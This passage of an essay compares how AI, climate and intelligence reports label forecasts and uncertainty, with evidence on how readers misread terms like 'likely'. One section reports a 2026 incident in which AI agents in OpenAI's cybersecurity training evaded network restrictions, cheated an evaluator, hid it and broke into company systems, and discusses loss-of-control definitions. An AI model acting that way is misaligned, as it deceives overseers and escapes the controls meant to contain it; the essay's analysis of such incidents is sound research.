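Bengio and colleagues organize their sections in the same way. "Key information" at the top gives the main points, "updates" records what has changed since the last edition, "evidence gaps" lists what researchers do not know, and "challenges for policymakers" explains why these gaps make decisions harder. In the section on capabilities by 2030, the gaps include when AI systems will gain particular abilities, whether training data will run short after 2030, and how far AI can speed up its own development.

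Climate authors grade their confidence in each main conclusion. The AI report instead discusses its doubts in one place, which leaves room to explain why the evidence is thin, but readers cannot always tell which earlier statements the doubts apply to. Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that energy shortages will "likely" not stop the growth of computing power this decade. Climate authors and intelligence analysts use "likely" for a fixed range of probabilities, but neither the introduction of the AI report nor its section on 2030 ties the word to a probability.

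### Trends with conditions

Most of the section's own statements about 2030 are projections. The computing power that developers use to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, they could use about 3,000 times as much as today. But the key information at the top of the section projects growth of 125 times by 2030 without hard limits on energy, chips or data. The two figures look like the same trend extended for three years (5³ = 125) and for five (5⁵ = 3,125). The section does not explain the difference, and a policymaker who reads only the key information sees only the smaller number.

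Another projection concerns AI agents, systems that act with little supervision. Researchers collected 170 software and research tasks and measured how long each took a human professional. The best agents could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with an 80% success rate, and the length of task they could handle had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. Bengio and colleagues project that, if the trend holds, agents will complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

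They add that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised professional work, and that the test tasks leave out the incomplete information and limited resources of real projects. The choice of success rate also changes the starting point. At 50%, the best agents could already complete tasks of two and a half hours, at least five times as long as at 80%.

The doubling time matters even more. Starting from half an hour, four years of doubling every seven months gives about 58 hours, or seven working days. Doubling every four months gives about 2,050 hours, or a year of full-time work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that gives this same range of four to seven months, and writes that agents will "soon" complete work that takes programmers days or weeks if the rate continues. The panel states this condition but does not say how much the results differ across the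 range.

### Borrowed odds

Bengio and colleagues got their probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on extinction risk. In one of its studies, experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching scores of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In July 2026, the UN panel was already reporting a top score of 88% on FrontierMath.

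Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with proven skill at forecasting. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.

Printing both medians shows readers the disagreement, which matters for some decisions. For example, a precaution that is justified only if the chance is above 10% looks worthwhile on the AI experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'. However, the section describes the study as a pilot and omits the number of participants and the spread of their answers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both contributed to the report, ask for more than this in a published forecast.

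Attributing the odds to particular groups lets the writers give a number without endorsing it. Intelligence analysts cannot do this, because their agency's estimate is supposed to be its own judgement. Attribution makes it easier to include a claim that the writing team could not agree on, but the reader never learns how likely the team itself thinks the claim is.

### Four scenarios without odds

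The same section ends with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, built them from published research, past trends and interviews with nine experts. The safety report pairs each scenario with a technology that once followed a similar path.

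| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need close supervision | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
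| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future course of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions and worried about developments that nobody had thought of.

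The scenarios would in any case be hard to assign probabilities that add up to 100%, because they overlap and leave out some possibilities. For example, AI progress could be fast until 2027 and then stop, which fits parts of two scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues also say the set is incomplete, and they add eight variants, ranging from AI as a narrow tool to superintelligence.

The experts could have solved that problem by giving odds for ranges of the length of software task that AI could finish in 2030, such as under a day, a day to a month, and over a month. An annex already compares the scenarios by this measure. Nine people's answers would have been a weak basis for a probability, but they would have shown whether an expert who called rapid acceleration "plausible" meant 2% or 30%. Kent found the same confusion over the phrase "a serious possibility" in 1951.

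Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts expected levels of performance matching the two middle scenarios, although all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range. Bengio and colleagues left this out when they reprinted the scenarios, and wrote that there was little expert consensus on which path was most likely. Their readers see four descriptions of about the same length and may assume that the scenarios are about equally likely.

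The forecasters who gave the 8% and 20% a few pages earlier were answering a different question from how likely the fourth scenario is. Readers may also confuse the two questions, since both involve a dramatic acceleration, but AI progress could speed up for two years and still leave the systems short of human ability in 2030.

Scenarios that start from the present also become outdated quickly. In the first scenario, AI stays near its level of late 2025. By July 2026, the UN panel had found that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. AI could still plateau before 2030, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

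### Speculation among the findings

The *Preliminary Report* covers a wider range of subjects, from farming to children's rights, in a much shorter text. It has no defined scale for confidence or likelihood, so it presents its "possible future" trajectories for AI without such ratings. In these trajectories, agents begin to handle real-world tasks in the short term. In the medium term, AI learns to reason about causes, and networks of agents work together. In the long term, agents organise and improve themselves, and the technology accelerates exponentially.

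The panel gives no dates, conditions or odds for these stages and cites no sources for them, though it supports most of its other claims with references. That makes the stages speculation in the sense defined earlier. The word "possible" partly labels them as such, but the list appears in a chapter called "Findings by domain", and the panel writes in the same section's summary, without any qualifier, that the field is advancing towards "self-improving systems".

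The panel treats economic forecasts more carefully. It contrasts a cautious estimate, that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, with a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It explains that the results depend on assumptions, including how fast firms adopt AI and how easily machines can replace workers, so readers can see why the forecasts differ and consider which assumptions seem reasonable.

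The panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters with a median of about 1.2% a year for 2030, but it is unclear what this important number measures. The main text describes it as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would include everything else that makes firms more efficient.

Near the end of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names seven areas where it cannot "draw confident scientific conclusions". They include the effect of AI on jobs, whether faster work on single tasks adds up to faster economic growth, how much AI helps private groups make biological weapons, and whether existing rules on AI are effective. For each area, the panel briefly states what is known and what is missing. For example, AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological agent, but nobody knows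 how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

Even a strict rule against speculation allows this kind of statement. It is also more useful than a general warning about uncertainty, because governments can see which research to pay for. However, the panel presents the seven areas only as examples, and it leaves out the two subjects on which its forecasts are boldest, the future pace of AI progress and the loss of human control over AI. The executive summary warns that loss of control, among other problems, "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

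### Who answers for the text

The AI reports have looser arrangements for approval than climate summaries or intelligence estimates.

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the safety report, but according to its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or any government. The OECD paper is a working paper, so its opinions belong to its authors. The UN panel's members declare "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell whether 39 members or 25 supported a particular sentence. Dissenting notes would have shown this and been especially useful for the long-term trajectories.

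| Text | Kind of statement | Label | Placement | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, trends | Projection | "If" clauses and undefined words such as "likely" | Key information and main text, with doubts under "evidence gaps" | The chair |
| Bengio and colleagues, expert odds | Forecast | Percentages, with the group that gave them | Main text | The chair for printing them, the forecasters for the numbers |
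| Hobbs and colleagues | Scenario | "Plausible", with no odds | A separate paper, reprinted in the safety report | The paper's authors |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, trends | Projection | "If this rate continues" | Executive summary | The panel, by broad agreement |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, trajectories | Speculation | "Possible", with no dates or odds | Chapter of findings | The panel, by broad agreement |

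These arrangements let experts publish uncomfortable claims without first persuading every government. Delegates who challenged the word "unequivocally" in a climate summary would probably have removed any mention of self-improving agents. But because no government has accepted the claims, officials can ignore them more easily.

The reports are also less independent of each other than they appear. Of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, one was Bengio and six were senior advisers to the safety report. Two of those advisers' colleagues, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit with Bengio on the UN panel. The panel cites the safety report for several of its claims, including its account of the evidence dilemma. Agreement among the reports therefore amounts to less than three separate confirmations.

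### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition of their report to help governments with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof. It covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, where the dilemma is sharpest, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Some of these emerging risks, such as AI-generated fake images, have many recorded cases, while the evidence for others consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Much of the report would have been left out if it had included only observed harms.

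The dilemma is close to Collingridge's, but he recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse, and the UN panel warns that mistakes with AI are not always reversible. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because governments can get evidence sooner by supporting better tests, monitoring systems after release and collecting reports of incidents. Bengio and colleagues also recommend planning for several scenarios at once and watching for signs such as better performance on real tasks. These recommendations don't settle how strong the evidence has to be before a government acts.

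The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This was a new kind of evidence because the panel's main example of AI systems breaking safety instructions had until then come from laboratories, where critics can object that the researchers set up the situation.

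The panel's September brief on the incident separates evidence from forecast more clearly than its July report did. According to the United Nations' press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief distinguishes what the incident shows from what could happen later. It does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, and it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

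Even with that separation, readers can easily misread the evidence, because the two reports define "loss of control" differently. The panel uses it to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The agents at OpenAI arguably met the panel's definition for a time, but not the stricter one, because people stopped them. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The incident does not refute that statement, but a reader who missed the difference in definitions might think it did.

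Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents in the incident did what their developers had built them to do. They say the developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the incident shows poor security at a company, and choosing it as the subject of a first brief made an ordinary failure look like a new class of danger.

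They also object to the panel using the agents' own words as evidence. Some agents had written about a "sacrifice", and the panel concluded that these agents had willingly risked their reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context, and does not reveal intentions. The panel had tried to prevent this objection by explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think it did not keep to that definition.

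The objection is stronger against some forecasts than others. If an agent has got around a network restriction, similar agents may do so again, and records of network traffic are enough to support that forecast, whatever the agents' notes mean. A forecast that future agents will hide long-term plans from their developers depends more on how researchers interpret the text, so the panel needs to show that the text predicts what agents do.

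Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's statement that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood exists. They call this a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern. The statement fairly describes the state of research, and Narayanan and Kapoor came to much the same conclusion. But it gives no reasons for either view, so readers cannot judge whether the two camps have equally good arguments.

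Tucker and colleagues would hold companies liable for the harm they cause, rather than rely on a disputed catastrophe. This requires no forecast, because a court can look at what happened. The panel also discusses liability, but sees difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care, and handling losses too large for one firm to pay.

The last difficulty is that a company may be unable to pay for all the damage it causes, which makes a forecast necessary again. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own average loss is only $100 million. Liability gives it a reason to spend up to about $100 million on prevention, when up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for everyone else. To decide how much inspections or compulsory insurance are worth as ways to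 make up the difference, a government needs some idea of whether the risk is nearer 1% or one in a million.

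## Do readers understand the labels?

Climate assessors and intelligence analysts include weakly supported claims in their reports, assuming that terms such as "unlikely" or "low confidence" will keep readers from mistaking a guess for a finding. If readers misunderstand these terms, the case for leaving such claims out is stronger. Psychologists have tested the terms on thousands of members of the public and a few hundred intelligence analysts, but hardly ever on the ministers and officials who receive the reports.

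### Climate terms in 17 languages

In the largest test, the psychologist David Budescu of Fordham University and his team collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, each with one of four likelihood terms, and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One randomly chosen group could look up the terms in the IPCC's table. The other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

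In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the average answer for "very unlikely", which means at most 10%, was 41%. A press release from Fordham University says the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. Printing the percentage range in the sentence helped most with the two extreme terms.

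| Term | Official range | Estimates inside it, table available | Estimates inside it, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |
| Average | | 27% | 40% |

Random guesses from 0 to 100 would have landed inside the official range about 22% of the time, since the four ranges cover 10, 33, 34 and 10 points of the scale. People who could consult the table did only slightly better. The measure is harsh, because it counts an answer of 85% for "very likely" as wrong, but reading "very unlikely" as 41% is a serious mistake even by a more lenient measure.

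*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in Budescu's survey opened the table only about one time in eight. That cannot explain why 60% of estimates fell outside the range even when the range was in the sentence. Some readers may have found the IPCC's overlapping ranges confusing. Others may have answered with their own opinion, since interpretations varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change. This could also be a problem for reports on other subjects that divide their readers.

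Another remedy is to redefine the terms to match how readers understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, took the numbers that over 300 Americans attached to the four terms and calculated the cut-off points that best separated the terms. When they tested the new ranges on British and Australian participants, roughly 40 to 50% of answers fell inside them, compared with 25 to 27% for the IPCC's ranges.

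One of their two methods, though, gives "likely" a range of 40 to 75%, so an author could call an event likely while thinking it would probably not happen. Budescu's advice to the IPCC avoids this problem by illustrating "likely" with a range of 60 to 85%. He also recommended using ranges that do not overlap, putting a number beside every term, and letting authors print a narrower range when they have the evidence.

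### Words against numbers in intelligence

Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with the American intelligence scale. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight forecasts from published US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. One group saw only the words. Other groups could click on a link to the table, hover over the term to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it.

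When labels appeared without numbers, 59% of readers' best estimates fell inside the official range. Providing the numbers through a link raised this to 64%, and a pop-up raised it to 65%, but putting them in brackets raised it to 82%. Only about half of the people offered a link or pop-up used it even once.

The researchers' main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points of a total spread of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. These figures understate how well people did, because a reader who gives a narrower range than the official one gets a lower score even if every value in it is correct. For example, a reader who takes "likely" (55–80%) to mean 65–75% scores only 40%.

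The American terms may have fared better than the IPCC's because their ranges do not overlap and are less extreme. The participants had also signed up for news of a research project, so they were probably more interested in such questions than the average reader. Those who were good with numbers followed the scale more closely.

If readers rely on the number, report writers might drop the word. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented forecast that used NATO's terms. Those who saw only a numerical range understood it about as well as those who saw a word and a range, and both groups did much better than those who saw only the word. Among people who saw only a word, the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although everyone had just seen the official table. The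 forecast may have encouraged that answer, since it was about the chance that half of a group of civilians would survive.

Intelligence analysts, like other people, differ in how they use and interpret probability terms. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts listed the terms they used for probabilities. They produced 170 different phrases, and even "likely" and "unlikely" appeared on only about 70 of the lists. Each analyst used their own phrases fairly consistently, so the confusion is mainly between people. When Ho and colleagues tested 34 Canadian and 27 British analysts, both groups ranked the official terms in the official order but attached different numbers to them.

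Pictures are not clearly better than words at conveying probability. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group. The chart used a word, the darkness of the line or its thickness to show how likely each person was to belong to the group. Words conveyed the probability better than thickness and about as well as darkness, but people disagreed widely about what all three meant.

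Many analysts resist numbers, but the resistance can fade. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed a score out of ten beside its probability terms. According to its head, the staff objected at first, then got used to the scores and paid more attention to their estimates. In Irwin and Mandel (2022), *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, 41 analysts were about equally split between words and numbers, while most non-experts preferred numbers. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative.

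### What "unlikely" suggests

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still leave readers with different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, Nature Climate Change, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean roughly 20%. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. After "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 97% chose a reason against a flood, such as the distance from the river. After "there is a small possibility", only 20% chose one.

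People also took "unlikely" as a sign of disagreement. When a scientist on a discussion panel called a temperature rise unlikely, 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of a small possibility. In another experiment, 802 people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree |
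|---|---|
| Unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| Small probability that it will | 59 |
| 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| Likely that it will not | 40 |

The last row suggests that the problem comes from denying the outcome, whatever term the author uses. Juanchich and colleagues think that people often say "unlikely" to contradict somebody who sounds too sure, and that readers notice this. The word also made people think of extreme outcomes. When asked to name an "unlikely" sea-level rise, 60% of participants picked one that none of the climate models had produced.

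The effect shrank or vanished when the projected change was larger than people already expected, and it was weaker for rainfall than for temperature. The four wordings in the table produced the same level of concern about climate change, although "a small probability" raised concern in a later experiment. All the participants lived in the UK, and nobody has shown that officials react the same way. "Unlikely" is the right word when authors want readers to set a claim aside, such as the claim that current warming is natural.

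The finding matters most for rare disasters, where an author wants officials to prepare for something that will probably not happen. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people playing a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". On the British intelligence scale, an analyst who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% has to call it "unlikely".

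### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Authors may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a study of personalised nutrition, summarises some experiments in which admitting uncertainty made scientists seem less credible and others in which it made them seem more so. Where trust is already low, people may suspect that officials who admit doubt are avoiding responsibility. But claims of absolute safety tend to provoke more mistrust than admissions of uncertainty do.

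People can also trust a source more while being less persuaded by it. Juanchich and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Covid-19 vaccines in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more inclined to trust the source. A health minister might regard that as a failure, but it is closer to a success for an official report, which is supposed to inform the decision.

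Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when an event given a low probability happened, numbers protected the forecaster's credibility better than words. When the event did not happen, words did better. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Analysts who fear that a stated 10% will make them look foolish if the event happens may therefore lose less credibility with the number than with words, at least among the public.

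Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse. This makes words useful for persuasion. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people used words strategically when they wanted to persuade. This held in an experiment with academic researchers who reported the results of economics papers to government policymakers, and in a separate experiment with members of the public.

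### Two low-confidence judgements

Readers find confidence levels harder to understand than likelihood terms. A confidence level should change how wide a range the reader has in mind. If "likely" suggests 55–80%, low confidence might widen that to 40–90%, with roughly the same midpoint. Irwin and Mandel found that both analysts and non-experts instead treated confidence as another word for probability, so they shifted the midpoint and judged low-confidence forecasts less likely to come true.

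On 25 January 2025 the CIA announced a low-confidence judgement that Covid-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one, though it said both remained plausible. It had previously said it could not choose between them. "More likely" means only a chance above 50%, so the statement meant roughly that the evidence was weak and leaned slightly towards a laboratory.

Some headlines reported only that the CIA now favored the laboratory theory, which made a slight lean sound like a conclusion. Readers who did see "low confidence" could wrongly decide that the CIA did not believe its own judgement. It would have helped both groups to know that in 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council had judged, also with low confidence, that a natural origin was more likely. Agencies can easily reach opposite low-confidence judgements when the evidence is thin, and neither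 judgement refutes the other.

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said they had been obliterated. Within days, news organisations reported a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which found that the strikes had probably delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. The agency described the assessment as preliminary and low confidence, since nobody had inspected the sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials cited those labels as a reason to dismiss it.

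Low confidence was a good reason to wait for more evidence, but it did not support the claim of obliteration, because an uncertain estimate of a few months could be too long as well as too short. The president had made his claim within hours of the strikes, on less evidence than the analysts had. On 25 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that several key facilities would take years to rebuild, but gave no confidence level. In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years. The early estimate of a few months may well have been too low.

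The labelled estimate was easier to attack than the unlabelled claim, which gives agencies a reason to leave the label off next time. The American practice of grading confidence without defining the grades also leaves estimates open to misreading. An opponent can quote "low confidence" as an admission of error, and nothing in the phrase corrects that reading.

### What authors should print

The best-supported change is to put the probability range in the same sentence as the term, or to use the range alone. This raised correct readings by 13 percentage points for climate terms and by 23 for American intelligence terms, while a link or pop-up added only 5 or 6. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, notes that researchers who study probability terms agree in criticising words used alone. Recent reports on AI use "likely"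 without defining it, so their readers cannot even look up the range.

These gains were found almost entirely among members of the public. Analysts also misread one another's words, so they would probably benefit too, but how much ministers and their advisers would benefit is a guess. Labels may work less well in reports on new technology than in most others, because people read the same term differently depending on how severe or memorable the outcome is.

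For low probabilities, "a 10–33% chance that it will happen" is safer than "unlikely", because it keeps the reader's attention on the event. Confidence levels need more than a number. An analyst who has low confidence in a forecast about a battery maker could write: "There is a 55–80% chance that the company will begin mass production by 2031. This estimate depends on one source, and a second could change it a lot in either direction." None of these experiments tested wording like this, but it explains what low confidence means, and an official who quoted it in full would have trouble using it as proof that the company won't meet that date.

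## Do the labels survive summary and quotation?

People in those experiments could read the original sentence. Most ministers, legislators and voters get a summary, a press release or a line in a speech, and whoever shortens the text decides whether the label stays. Putting the speculative material in a separate chapter does not remove the risk. The Office of Technology Assessment printed its labelled story about Charlottesville as an appendix, and three years later a publisher moved it to the front of a book.

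The label failed for a different reason in each of four well-known cases, so no single rule would have prevented them all.

### The Iraq white paper

In October 2002 Congress was about to vote on authorising a war against Iraq. It received the classified intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons on the evening of 1 October, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. Members also wanted something they could cite in open debate, so the CIA released an unclassified white paper on 4 October. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), by Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller, compares the two texts.

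| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes | "Iraq has continued" them |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents |
| Dissents by the Department of Energy, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau | "Most analysts", with the minority's reason given only once |
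| Low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda | Nothing |
| No reference to an attack on the United States in the sentence on delivering biological agents | "Including potentially against the US Homeland" |

Readers of the phrase "most analysts" couldn't tell who disagreed. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had the most experience with centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. A reader who knew that would give the minority much more weight than its size alone would justify.

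The missing judgement about al-Qaeda mattered most for the vote. On 7 October President Bush warned that Iraq could decide on any day to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists. The intelligence agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to take that risk unless he feared an attack that would end his rule. A war would create that fear, so the agencies' view was a reason for caution about the policy the white paper seemed to support.

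The white paper also left out a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents, so not every change made Iraq look more dangerous.

Members of Congress could read the full estimate, about 90 pages long, in a secure room. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing the staff who guarded the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary.

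That July the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. But the committee also found that the main judgements in the classified version were overstated or unsupported, according to Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Keeping "we judge" would have shown readers that they were reading an estimate, but the estimate would still have been wrong. The confidence levels were also less informative than they looked because, according to the paper on confidence that ODNI released, nobody had defined them.

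The white paper may not have been a summary of the estimate. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, found a draft of the paper from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate. If so, its writers wrote a public case and failed to add the caveats, rather than deleting them.

A law passed in 2004 requires officials to check whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties", and the National Intelligence Council now prints a box explaining its terms in every product. Both measures improve the estimate itself, but a rewritten public version could still lose the caveats. Publishing the original wording is a better safeguard. In 2007 the government did this with the key judgements of its Iran estimate, and included the explanation of likelihood and confidence at the front. When some sentences have to stay secret, the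 agencies that signed the estimate can check that the remaining ones keep their qualifiers and dissents.

### The reactor study and its summary

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began a study of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

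Commercial reactors of the kind Rasmussen studied had never melted their fuel, so his team had no accidents to count. The team listed the chains of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the probabilities. For example, if a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail one time in 100, both happen once in 100,000 years.

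The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one pipe break in ten has a cause that also disables the pumps, such as an earthquake, the pipe and pumps fail together about once in 9,000 years, eleven times as often as they would if the failures were independent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in October 1975, put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody. The chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at any of the 100 reactors was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing as many in an American city.

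The comparison with meteors came from a 12-page executive summary. Its graphs counted only people who would die soon after an accident, as a footnote explained. A table elsewhere in the summary shows that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor each year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 cancers a year. If that rate lasted 30 years, there would be about 5,000 cases. The rate would fall over time, so the real total would be somewhat lower, but still hundreds of times the number in the graph.

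According to the summary, other man-made and natural events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause accidents with "large numbers of fatalities". The press release simplified this further, to a claim that nuclear plants were 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to produce "fatal accidents" of any size.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear power, complained about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but called the summary "a poor description of the contents", though it was "by far the most widely read part". The group was certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the range of error, partly because the team had no good way to count failures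 with a shared cause. The group could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and stopped regarding the overall risk estimate as reliable. Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent Congress the new instructions to staff. Staff could send out the study only with the critical review attached, and had to mention the wide uncertainty whenever they compared nuclear risks with others.

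By then the number had been circulating for more than three years. Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC's staff and not the physicist, sent an appeal board a survey of how officials had used the study. Only three uses in licensing and safety work needed reconsidering. But in correspondence, most references did not properly explain how uncertain the results were.

The NRC's withdrawal also lost a qualification when it was reported. Days later, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. The NRC had disowned the report's summary and overall figure, but it still wanted its staff to use the method more widely.

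The fuss over the headline number also drew attention away from the most useful result of Rasmussen's study, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the withdrawal, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a stuck valve. The operators misread it and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

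Attaching the review to every copy was a sensible fix, but few people who quote a number from a summary go back to the original document. In a later study of five plants, the NRC warned directly under a graph that any figure below one in 100,000 per reactor per year should be viewed "with caution". Anyone who copies the graph will probably copy the note. The 1975 graphs also had notes, but these understated the uncertainty, giving an error of a factor of five in either direction. The newer note is better because it identifies the numbers readers should not rely on.

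The 1975 summary was written to make a case for the safety of reactors, but the document behind it was more complicated. Harold Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement and should never have been attached. *Uncertainty* recommends that the traceable account climate authors keep should run from the chapter through to the summary, so a reviewer can compare the wording in each. This is only a partial defence, because it does not help if the chapter is wrong.

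### The glaciers and the year 2035

A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that, if the present rate continued, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner "is very high". The phrase resembled an official label, but the IPCC's list used "very likely" for likelihood and "very high" for confidence.

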